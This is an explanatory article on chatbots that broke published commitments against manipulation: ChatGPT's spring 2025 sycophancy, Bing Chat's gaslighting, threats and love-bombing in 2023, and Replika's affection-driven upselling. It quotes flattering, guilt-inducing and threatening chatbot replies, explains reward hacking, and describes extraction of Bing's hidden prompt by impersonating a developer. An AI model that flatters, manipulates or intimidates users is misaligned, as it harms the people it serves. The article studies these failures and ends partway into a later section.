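# When deployed chatbots broke published promises not to manipulate users

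## What chatbot makers promised, and how chatbots learn to behave

Chatbot makers publish rules for how their chatbots should treat users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its rules the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated 11 April, says that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them". By the end of that month, a Reddit user had asked ChatGPT about a joke business that would sell "shit on a stick". The reply, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, included the words "Honestly? This is absolutely brilliant." According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, ChatGPT also called the idea "viral gold" and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

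Chatbots have flattered users, among other things, despite rules or assurances from their makers. Microsoft's Bing Chat put emotional pressure on users in February 2023, and disputes followed over Replika, Character.AI, Meta's assistants, xAI's character Ani and ChatGPT itself. Families and state governments have sued, and legislators have passed laws on companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or characters for users to have continuing relationships with. Whether a company broke its word in any of these cases depends on which rule or assurance it is held to, and on how much written text can shape a system that learns its behavior from examples and scores.

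### Manipulation, sycophancy and emotional reliance

Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, for example through guilt, false urgency or concealment. Suppose a user types "goodnight" and the chatbot answers that it will be lonely and asks how the user can leave it like this. The reply tries to make the user feel guilty about leaving and gives no reason to stay.

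Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The chatbot cannot know, and OpenAI labels it a violation to reply that she surely will if he is truly sorry.

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot that displaces other people or interferes with daily life. For example, a student might stop seeing friends because spending the evening with the chatbot is easier. The term describes what happens to the user over weeks or months, so any single reply may look fine on its own.

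These often occur together, but they can also occur separately. The goodnight message that makes a user feel guilty contains no flattery, and praising a bad business plan doesn't necessarily make anyone lonely. A person can also come to depend on a chatbot because it is truthful, kind and available at three in the morning.

### Which texts count

A behavior specification is a document in which a developer states how its model, the trained program inside a chatbot, should behave. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, fifteen months after the trouble with Bing Chat. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its equivalent a constitution. It published the first version, a list of principles, in 2023 and a much longer text in January 2026. In the longer text, Anthropic rules out manipulating users, asks Claude to avoid flattery, and accepts only the kind of reliance on Claude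 that a person would endorse on reflection.

Critics and courts also draw on other texts, which differ in whom they bind and whether they influence the model.

| Text | Audience | Public? | Does it enter training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior specification | Staff, the public and the model | Yes, though not in every detail | Yes, as one influence among several |
| Usage policy | Users and outside developers | Yes | Little; the company mostly enforces it against accounts |
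| Marketing claim or public safety statement | Customers, regulators, the press | Yes | No |
| Internal standard | Staff and contractors | No, short of a leak or a lawsuit | It can, through the people who write and score answers |
| System prompt | The model, at the start of a conversation | Usually not | No; it acts on a model that has finished training |

A usage policy is mostly a set of conditions for the customer, though people easily mistake it for a promise about the chatbot. In one example in the April 2025 Model Spec, an outside developer has built a product on an OpenAI model and instructs the model to deflect when users ask which model it is. OpenAI wants the model to comply, but adds that using a model's answers to mislead people may break its usage policies, and that it may then act against the developer's account. The public can therefore learn from a usage policy's ban on deception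 what OpenAI might police afterwards, but not what the model will do when a developer asks it to mislead users.

Marketing claims and safety statements reach far more people than a specification does. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an analysis of the ChatGPT episode of April 2025, presents the Model Spec's rule on sycophancy alongside OpenAI's public commitments to "rigorous measurement" and "proactive risk mitigation". Commitments like these are hard to test against a given reply because they are promises about the company's conduct, and one can check them only by finding out what the company measured.

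Internal standards are even harder to examine. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that it has non-public policies, and says the assistant should not reveal them or system messages. It also says that the public text may leave out details but is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior", so in the cases ahead, OpenAI cannot easily defend a reply by pointing to a private rule that permits it.

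The system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually unseen by the user. The company can rewrite it within hours, while retraining a model takes far longer. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in ChatGPT. The April 2025 text contains no such commitment.

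### OpenAI's rules in spring 2025

Two versions of the Model Spec, dated 12 February and 11 April 2025, are relevant to the events of that spring. In both, OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. Users and outside developers cannot override platform-level rules. User-level rules are defaults that a user or developer can override by explicitly asking for something else. Even hints, such as the user's tone, can override a guideline.

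The rule closest to a ban on manipulation is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), under the heading "Don't have an agenda". In the 12 February and April versions, OpenAI wrote that the assistant must never try to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Its list of ways to steer includes psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis of some viewpoints.

The clause is strongly worded, but its scope is uncertain. It opens a chapter on truth-seeking, and the rules that follow deal mostly with opinions and controversial topics. The words "of its own" narrow it further. If a company writes guilt-laden farewells into its product to keep people talking, the agenda belongs to the company. One can answer that the assistant still carries out that agenda and that OpenAI wrote "directly or indirectly", so both readings are defensible. The Model Spec also has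 a platform-level rule that explicitly mentions manipulation, but it forbids the assistant from helping someone manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. It doesn't cover how ChatGPT treats the person using it.

The rule against sycophancy is much plainer. In both versions, OpenAI wrote that the facts in an answer should not change with the user's phrasing, and that the assistant should not change its position merely to agree. When a user asks for criticism, the assistant should act as a "firm sounding board" and avoid being "a sponge that doles out praise". The examples set a fairly high standard. In one, a user shares a haiku, and OpenAI counts a warm reply as a violation because it fails to mention that the poem lacks the traditional five, seven and five syllables. But this is a user-level rule, so anyone who explicitly asks for uncritical praise can have it.

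In April OpenAI also tightened a related rule. The February text had allowed "white lies" where they were "necessary for being a good conversational partner". The April version removed that exception, stated that even white lies meant to make someone feel better "are not allowed", and included a cross-reference to the rule on sycophancy. ChatGPT began telling users comforting untruths soon after this change.

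The April text both encourages and limits engagement. Under a guideline called "Be engaging", the assistant should recognize when a user wants entertainment or company and try to provide it. It should not wind a conversation down before the user does. If a user mentions plans to watch a movie tonight, OpenAI treats "Have fun" as a violation because it signals an ending, and approves of asking whether the user has picked something out. Once the user says goodbye, the assistant should say goodbye too, and OpenAI marks the reply "Is there anything else I can help you with?" as a failure to notice what the user wants. Under another guideline, the assistant should behave like "a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", unless someone requests otherwise.

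Neither guideline deals with dependence. The closest wording is in the rule on mental health, where OpenAI asks the assistant to gently encourage users to seek additional support when appropriate, and never to change or quit the conversation. In the April 2025 text, OpenAI did not ask the assistant to notice that a user has withdrawn from other people, and it did not address emotional reliance in the Model Spec until its October 2025 revision. The April text also lacks the later commitment, which OpenAI described in March 2026, to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

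The earlier examples differ in which of these clauses they break, if any. Promising the unfaithful user that his girlfriend will forgive him breaks the rules on lying and sycophancy but involves no agenda. The guilt-tripping reply to a goodnight breaks the guideline on answering a goodbye in kind, but it breaks the agenda rule only on the broader reading. The student who gives up friends for ChatGPT may have received months of replies that comply with every clause, including the one about keeping conversations open.

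### How a chatbot gets its behavior

A model learns its behavior in stages, and a written rule can be lost at any of them, so putting a rule in OpenAI's Model Spec does not guarantee that ChatGPT will follow it. OpenAI described its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. Other developers use broadly similar methods.

In **pre-training**, the developer trains a network on a very large body of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the same style, whether a legal brief, a love letter or a sales pitch. The developer's rules play no part at this stage. The training text includes flattering and manipulative language, so later stages have to train the model not to use it.

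**Fine-tuning on example answers.** Next, the developer collects what OpenAI calls ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and trains the base model to imitate them. At this stage, the model learns rules only through the examples. If none of them shows how to answer a lonely user who says goodnight, the model has to extrapolate from others. If an existing model wrote the examples, the new model can pick up that model's habits.

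**Reinforcement learning.** The model now produces its own answers. The developer scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals, and the developer uses several at once. OpenAI says its signals are based on whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The Model Spec is therefore only one of these considerations, and the outcome depends on how much weight each one gets.

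A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the weights can do. Take only two signals, fit with the rules and approval by users, and let the total be their weighted sum:

score = w₁ × (fit with the rules) + w₂ × (user approval)

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for fit and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If fit has a weight of 0.7 and approval a weight of 0.3, the honest answer wins, 0.78 to 0.69. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer wins, 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though the rule hasn't changed. Real systems are far more complicated, and OpenAI's account does not give its weights.

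There is also reason to expect approval to gain influence relative to the other signals. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, suggests that this kind of training will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to improve. The lecturer offers this as an intuition, not a measured result, but it fits here because praising people is easier than being right. Georgetown Law uses the common term "reward hacking" for the result, in which a model raises its score by winning superficial approval.

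A model can learn the wrong behavior even when the score used to train it is well chosen. OpenAI explained in 2026 that a model may give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations unlike those it trained on. For example, a model might learn to correct users on definitions and poems but still agree with a distressed user about a plan that will hurt him. OpenAI added that no training process can cover every situation that arises once many people use a product.

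**The system prompt.** When a user opens a conversation, the finished model receives the company's instructions, then any from an outside developer, then the user's message. OpenAI made its rule on sycophancy a default that developers can override. Under the April 2025 text, a developer who builds a companion app on an OpenAI model can ask for an adoring partner, and the model should comply unless a platform-level rule forbids it. Features outside the model also affect how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec doesn't cover the whole product, which also includes memory of past conversations, users' custom instructions and monitoring.

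**Pre-release tests.** Before a new version goes out, the developer tries it. OpenAI listed its checks as they stood in spring 2025:

- automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality;
- hands-on sessions by experienced staff, which the company informally calls "vibe checks";
- safety tests, some of which could block a launch;
- an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

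A model can break a rule unnoticed before launch if no test checks for it. OpenAI had a published rule against flattery but no pre-launch check designed to detect it, and it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The A/B test recorded thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. OpenAI did not release the Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible, until March 2026.

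A last difficulty is that OpenAI aims to write the Model Spec up to about three months ahead of what its models do, and it concedes that training may lag behind a revision. So the 11 April ban on white lies may well not have influenced the model people were using two weeks later, but the rule on sycophancy had been in place, with the same wording, since February.

### When behavior contradicts a commitment

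Anyone who claims that a chatbot broke its maker's promise must show that the promise was in force at the time, that its wording covers the behavior, and that the behavior was typical or foreseeable and not just one odd reply.

Whether a promise was in force depends mostly on dates and versions. No one can fault a 2023 chatbot for breaking a 2025 rule. OpenAI has a further defense, since it stated in both spring versions that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In 2026 it wrote more bluntly that the document is not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly. On this reading, the Model Spec is a target, and a model that misses it does not show that OpenAI lied.

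That defense has limits. In the same article OpenAI writes that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature", and the document can do that only if people are free to point out when a chatbot departs from it. Such a departure does not seem to prove bad faith by itself, which requires evidence of what the company knew. Whether the disclaimer protects OpenAI in court is a separate question, particularly where its advertising carried no such caveat.

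Whether a chatbot broke a promise often depends on how the promise was worded. A complaint about flattery in April 2025 can be based on a specific clause, but a complaint about emotional reliance in the same month, however serious the harm, has to be based on a marketing claim, a safety statement or the general law.

Typical conduct is the hardest of the three to prove from outside. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A screenshot may also leave out an earlier message in which the user asked for exactly that kind of reply. But rarity does not excuse everything. OpenAI refers in its Model Spec to hundreds of millions of users, and a reply given to one user in 100,000 reaches 1,000 people for every 100 million. Uncommon conduct can therefore still be foreseeable, for example where training rewarded it or staff had warned of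 it.

The praise for the joke business easily meets the first two conditions. Alone, it would be weak evidence for the third, since the Reddit user was plainly trying to get an absurd answer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a user said he would stop taking his medication and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* has a very similar story from BBC News, and both may well come from the same screenshot. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, reported more general complaints from users. OpenAI's own statement of 2 May settles the point. The company wrote that an update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", which the Model Spec explicitly discourages.

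## Bing Chat's emotional pressure on users, February 2023

Microsoft had not published a behavior specification for Bing Chat when it opened the chatbot to its first users on 7 February 2023. A complaint about Bing Chat therefore has to be based on Microsoft's general AI principles, its executives' statements around the launch, or the hidden instructions that users soon extracted.

### What Microsoft had published

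Microsoft adopted six AI principles in 2018: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. Microsoft (2022) turned these into requirements for its product teams in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard. None of the requirements forbids a system from manipulating its users. A rule on disclosure uses the verb "manipulate", but it refers to AI that alters images, audio or video.

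A few requirements come close. Teams must help people stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also reduce output that demeans people, but that rule is about demographic groups and would not obviously cover an insult to one man's looks. The most relevant passage may be one on reliability, in which Microsoft told teams to identify the "operational factors" that affect safe use and set an acceptable range for each. Conversation length turned out to be one of these factors. It isn't publicly known whether the Bing team had set a range for it before launch, but Microsoft imposed one ten days after launch.

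Five days before the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the company's preparations in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023). He reported that tests with OpenAI in 2022 had identified "well-known risks", such as stereotypes and convincing falsehoods. When he mentioned the exploitation of "flaws in human nature", he was worried about people using AI to do it. The closest he came to a relevant promise was writing that the new technology must improve people's mental health and "well-being, instead of gradually eroding it", but he offered this as a goal for society, not as a description of Bing.

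In its narrower launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it and OpenAI had put safeguards in place against harmful content, and it listed misinformation, data safety and discriminatory material among the problems its teams were working on. On the same day, chief executive Satya Nadella said that AI should follow human preferences and social norms (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*, Associated Press). A chatbot that tells a man he doesn't love his wife arguably violates those norms, but Nadella's remark is too vague to test a reply against. None of these texts addressed whether the chatbot might manipulate users, so Microsoft did not break a specific promise on the subject.

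The hidden instructions had the same gap. Within days of the launch, users had got the chatbot to print its system prompt, which Microsoft calls a metaprompt. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did this by claiming to be a developer at OpenAI. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced the text and noted that others had obtained almost the same document by different methods. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine (*These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*).

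The prompt was far more practical than the public principles. It told the chatbot to keep its codename, Sydney, secret. Many of the rules covered searches, citations and formatting. Replies were supposed to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and to avoid controversy. The safety rules dealt with users who asked for harmful material, including users who tried to manipulate Sydney. Microsoft had written no rule about Sydney manipulating users, or about what it should do when a user disagreed with it, changed the subject or turned down its affection.

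### Three conversations

The first of the well-known conversations began on 12 February, when a Reddit user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot answered that the film, which had come out in December 2022, was not out yet. When the user objected that it was already 2023, the chatbot insisted that it was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. It then called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and wrote "You have not been a good user" and, a little later, "I have been a good Bing".

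Finally, the chatbot told the user to apologize, stop arguing or start a new conversation "with a better attitude", or it would end the conversation itself. Below this was a button with an apology already written on it. The button was probably an ordinary feature, since the hidden instructions required the chatbot to suggest the user's next message after every reply. The pressure began as gaslighting (making people doubt what they can plainly see) and then turned into guilt. Willison thought the screenshots probably weren't fake, because they resembled other reports and the user had an ordinary posting history.

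Von Hagen published his exchange with the chatbot on 14 February. He had asked for its honest opinion of him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched for his name, found his posts about its instructions and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It told him that its rules mattered more, that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. This was intimidation, though the chatbot apparently could not carry out its threats, because according to its hidden instructions it could act only within the chat box. Von Hagen had read those instructions, but an ordinary user would not have known about this limit.

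That evening, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours. The transcript runs to about 10,000 words, he said on The Ringer's podcast *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023). The chatbot told him its name was Sydney and that it loved him. When he replied that he was happily married and had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, it answered, "Actually, you're not happily married", and called the dinner boring (Mind Matters, *Love at First Click?*, 2023). It kept returning to its love for him even though he repeatedly tried to change the subject. *Sydney (Microsoft)*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that the chatbot insisted he should be with it instead of his wife.

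Roose asked whether he was being love-bombed, a term for overwhelming someone with affection to gain influence over them. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot denied trying to manipulate him and said it wanted to "love-learn" and "love-grow" with him. The term still fits, because the chatbot combined extravagant affection with repeated attempts to turn him against his wife and did not accept his refusals. Roose wrote in his column, republished by the NZ Herald, that he was "deeply unsettled" and that the AI in Bing was not ready for human contact.

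As far as the published exchanges show, none of the three users gave in to the chatbot's pressure. Roose and von Hagen both knew a lot about the technology, and the Reddit user had a phone that showed the right date. Their conversations are good evidence of what the chatbot would write, but little evidence of how a lonelier or more trusting person would have reacted.

### Microsoft's explanation and the turn limits

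A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside "our designed tone". Microsoft suggested this happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored the tone of the user's questions. It added that the mirroring problem took "a lot of prompting", so most users would not run into it.

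The model's input plausibly explains the mirroring. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) explains that the model received each user message together with the recent conversation, the hidden instructions and any search results. An argument therefore became part of the text the model used to produce its next reply. As the argument grew longer, the model had more of it to imitate, while the instructions stayed the same.

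But Microsoft's account only partly fits the three conversations. Roose's was long, and a model that had lost track of the current question might well return to an old topic. But he was not declaring love to the chatbot, so it was not copying his tone. The *Avatar* user stayed fairly polite, telling the chatbot at one point that he or she had "had a good intention towards you at all times". The chatbot repeated the same complaints almost word for word from one reply to the next, so if it was imitating anyone by then, it was probably imitating itself.

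The figure of 15 questions is doubtful too. Willison's account of the *Avatar* conversation includes twelve messages from the user, and the chatbot was already complaining about wasted time by the eighth. He presented these as highlights, so he may have left a few out. Von Hagen's case is harder to reconcile with the figure. The threatening reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", and under its hidden instructions the chatbot was supposed to introduce itself that way only at the start of a conversation. If it was following that rule, it threatened him in its first reply.

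In the same post, Microsoft reported that 71% of the feedback on AI-powered answers was a thumbs up. The company did not say how many people had voted or whether they were rating search answers or long conversations. Users could approve of most answers about recipes and travel plans even if a small number of conversations turned hostile, so the figure is almost no help in estimating how common the hostility was. Microsoft also welcomed people's use of chat for "social entertainment" and thanked those who had tested its limits, some in two-hour sessions. At this point, it was treating long conversations as both a problem and a sign of demand.

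On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns a session and 50 a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Starting a new session cleared the earlier conversation, so the model could no longer build on a long quarrel. OnMSFT, a news site about Microsoft, reported on 21 February that the company had relaxed its restrictions after one weekend. Search Engine Roundtable reported in September 2023 that the limit had been 30 turns per conversation for a few months. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote that month that "nobody hits 30" and that the limit now served mostly to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation.

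A limit of 5 turns would have made Roose's conversation impossible in a single session. It would also have stopped the *Avatar* exchange before the ultimatum, though not before the chatbot told the user that the year was 2022. It would not have prevented the threat to von Hagen if that came in the first reply. A limit of 30 turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had said the trouble began, so by the summer the company must either have fixed the problem in some other way or have accepted more risk.

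There are signs that Microsoft had fixed much of the problem. OnMSFT's *Bing Chat one month in* reported that Microsoft had adjusted the model as well as limiting turns, and that the changes together seemed to have helped. Roose later wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that Microsoft's new guardrails had neutralized the outbursts. Both are observers' impressions. Microsoft's April account mentions the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift" but gives no figures for hostile replies before and after it.

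Microsoft had a method that could have produced such figures. An automated system played the user in simulated conversations with Bing, and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, then labeled the conversations using guidelines written by experts. The company listed jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), harmful content and claims unsupported by sources as examples of what it measured, but did not mention guilt, threats or unwanted affection. Testing for those would have required the simulated user to disagree with the chatbot, or try to change the subject, for many turns.

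### Why it happened

Commentators offered several explanations in the weeks after the launch, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

One explanation for Bing's hostility was that Microsoft had released an early version of GPT-4 before it was ready. In February the company said only that Bing ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on it. Microsoft had therefore released the model to users before OpenAI did, but that does not prove the model was unfinished or that being unfinished made it hostile. Microsoft wrote in April that it had begun red-team testing, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, in late summer 2022, and that it later ran numerous rounds on Bing itself.

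The tests may have focused on other problems. In a tweet quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, Parakhin called this kind of failure "a genuine surprise" and said his team had been concentrating on accuracy and responsible-AI issues, among other matters. He also claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*, he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

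On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's own support forum about a rude chatbot called "Sidney". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted one of its replies, which begins, "You are either ignorant or stubborn." The thread does not prove that anyone on the Bing team had read it, but it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the behavior when a customer had reported it publicly where Microsoft invited such reports.

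The complaint also complicates the argument that GPT-4 caused the hostility, because it is unclear which model the Indian user was talking to. *Sydney Bing Wikipedia Article*, a draft history posted on LessWrong, dates the Indian tests of an early GPT-4 to some time in the winter of 2022. Microsoft told Semafor that its Indian tests had begun in late 2020 with earlier models. If one of those models wrote the rude replies, GPT-4 cannot have been the only source of the hostility.

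Willison had a different theory, based on the hidden instructions. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human ratings of its answers, and in more than two months of public use, he wrote, it had produced nothing like Bing's range of strange replies. He suspected that Microsoft had skipped this step and relied on written instructions to control the model. His guess is reasonable and would explain why a model told to be positive could become so unpleasant, but a system prompt is weak evidence for it, because a company can use both methods on the same model. The theory remains unconfirmed. Microsoft's April account described its instructions, filters and use of search results, but not how the model's conversational manner was trained.

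Others pointed to the model's training data. Willison thought it had absorbed too much bad science fiction. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, suggested that it had settled into a type of character common on the internet, someone talented and underappreciated who constantly feels disrespected. The quarrel about the date does read like an online argument, and internet training text would certainly include many of those. But ChatGPT was also trained on a great deal of internet text, so this explains the source of the material better than it explains why Bing used it so freely.

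Thompson noticed that whenever he got the chatbot to run a search, it tended to drop the Sydney character and return to being plain Bing. He thought the most recent answer had a particularly strong influence on the next one. This supports the idea that the model was continuing whatever kind of text was in front of it, whether a love scene or a list of search results. But the evidence is one user's experience over a few sessions, not a controlled experiment.

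### Did the testers ask for it?

By saying "provoked", Microsoft implied that users had brought these replies on themselves, and some of them had clearly tried to provoke the chatbot. Thompson spent about two hours coaxing it into inventing a vengeful alter ego called Venom. Copying other people's prompts had not worked, and he compared the process to learning to unlock a character in a video game. Roose said he had started his conversation after seeing screenshots of other people testing the chatbot's limits. Von Hagen had already tricked it into revealing its rules, and his question practically invited it to weigh those rules against his safety. Even the Indian user swore at the chatbot and threatened it as the argument went on, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

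There is good reason to doubt that ordinary users often encountered Sydney, because people were looking for strange replies and shared the strangest ones. Nobody published a random sample of conversations from that month, and Thompson's failed attempts suggest that at least some of the famous replies were hard to reproduce.

Provocation by users is a much weaker defense of the replies themselves. Roose may have gone looking for trouble, but he then spent much of an hour trying to change the subject, and he was no longer provoking the chatbot by then. Microsoft's testers had also spent months trying to get bad behavior out of the system, so the company should have expected determined users to do the same. Not all the targets set out to test it. The *Avatar* user had only asked Bing where the film was showing. Matt O'Brien, the Associated Press reporter who had covered the launch, was trying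 out the chatbot when it began complaining about past news coverage of its errors. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) recounts that it went on to call him ugly and compare him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

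## Replika and the farewell messages of companion apps

Microsoft presented Bing Chat as a search tool, so its declarations of love were clearly a malfunction. Replika, which the San Francisco startup Luka has offered since 2017, is designed to provide affection. Each user customizes an avatar and talks to it as a friend or romantic partner. Because the app is meant to create attachment, it is harder to say where manipulation begins.

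### What Luka promised and sold

Chow (2025) reported in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that Luka's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, hoped to give lonely people a supportive friend who would always be there. According to Reuters' *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (2025), Luka marketed Replika as a "virtual friend" that could improve users' emotional wellbeing. On a 2023 safety page cited by Scientific American, Luka said it had fine-tuned its models to respond more safely. Its marketing claim about wellbeing set no limit on how attached a user should become.

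As the technology improved, Luka programmed the companions for romance and used romance to sell a premium version. According to a complaint by three advocacy groups, a companion would send a blurred "romantic" image, and a user who clicked on it saw an offer to upgrade. The complaint also alleged that companions sent upgrade messages at especially emotional or sexually charged moments. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) mentions an earlier finding by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

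The evidence on what this did to users is mixed. A researcher whose work Scientific American describes found many users who said Replika had helped with mental-health problems or made them feel less alone. Some considered it better than their real friends because it listened and didn't judge. She also found that when one user asked whether suicide would be a good thing, Replika answered "it would, yes". Other studies that Chow summarizes found that users became attached within as little as two weeks, that some were "deeply connected or addicted", and that using the app increased social anxiety offline. According to one of these studies, the companions sped up relationships by giving presents and bringing up love. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, one of the groups behind the complaint, calls this love-bombing, which Roose had also accused Bing of.

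Kuyda told the Washington Post in 2024 that nobody can account for everything people say in a chat, and that better technology had brought a lot of progress. That is a fair answer to a complaint about one terrible reply, but a weaker one to complaints about features Luka chose to build, such as the "diary" in which a Replika records its supposed thoughts and feelings.

### The end of erotic role-play

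By early 2023, some users were complaining that they felt harassed by their companions' aggressively sexual messages. Luka then cut back sexual conversation so far that it ended some users' long-standing romantic role-play, according to 404 Media. Startup Daily's *After trying the AI chatbot that pretends to be your BFF*, written at the time, describes companions turning cold overnight and users crying about it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) calls the reactions grief-like.

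Replika hurt some people while it had erotic features and others when Luka removed them. People also grieve for relationships that were bad for them, so the grief doesn't prove that the romance had been good for these users. But it suggests that emotional reliance is much easier to prevent than to undo. Once users had built part of their lives around a companion, Luka couldn't change its character, even for a good reason, without hurting them. One might expect a company that advertises emotional benefits to plan for this, for example by giving notice and making the change gradually. The overnight switch suggests that Luka had not.

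### The Italian orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to suspend Replika in the country in February 2023, citing specific risks to children. In its final decision, dated 10 April 2025 according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *AI*, the Garante fined Luka €5 million and ordered it to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante made the decision public on 19 May.

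datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* gives the fullest English summary of the findings. Until 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing its users' data, and its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* adds that Luka also had not identified a legal basis for processing the data used to develop Replika's language model. Luka had said that minors could not use the service, but it did nothing to check users' ages at registration or afterwards.

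That last finding is the closest the case comes to a broken promise, because it compares a written statement with what the company did. Luka later introduced age checks, but the Garante's technical tests still found several deficiencies in them. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* notes that the app had begun asking users whether they were over 18, while both major app stores listed it as suitable from 17. A child can lie when asked this.

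The GDPR articles that Luka breached cover lawful processing, information for users, the responsibilities of data controllers, and data protection by design. None of them forbids manipulation. Luka could presumably have satisfied the Garante with a proper legal basis, a better privacy policy and working age checks, without changing what Replika said to lonely adults. A second investigation, also about data protection, concerns the training of Replika's language model, according to Legal60's *Italy’s Garante Imposes $5.64 Million On Luka For Violating Norms*. Luka did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the fine.

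### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can address advertising claims and manipulative design more directly than a data protection authority can. On 28 January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked it to investigate Luka. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint Over AI Chatbot* (2025), the groups alleged that Luka's ads promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstated research and included testimonials from people who didn't exist, some with real people's social media handles. They also alleged that Luka made its companions as human-like as possible and that this caused emotional dependence. Luka did not respond to several requests for comment from Time, which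 published Chow's article.

The allegations about advertising would be much easier to prove, because Luka's own records should show whether a testimonial came from a real user. To show that a design exploits people, the FTC would need evidence of its effects. It might also have to overcome the doubts of Andrew Ferguson, who had just become its chair and had written in September 2024 that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". The complaint doesn't oblige the FTC to investigate, and it is not clear what the commission has done about it.

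In June 2025, more than twenty groups filed another complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (Consumer Federation of America, 2025), about chatbots that pose as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. According to *TJLP and Partners File FTC Complaint Concerning Mental Health Chat(ter)bots* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025), these chatbots violate the companies' own terms, which prohibit users from seeking medical advice from the chatbots. Like OpenAI's usage policies, these terms bind the customer, not the chatbot. The outcome is also unclear.

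### How the farewell audit worked

None of these cases established how often companion apps pressure their users. De Freitas and colleagues measured one kind of pressure by looking at what the apps say when a user tries to leave. They chose this moment because a goodbye is an unusually clear statement of what the user wants.

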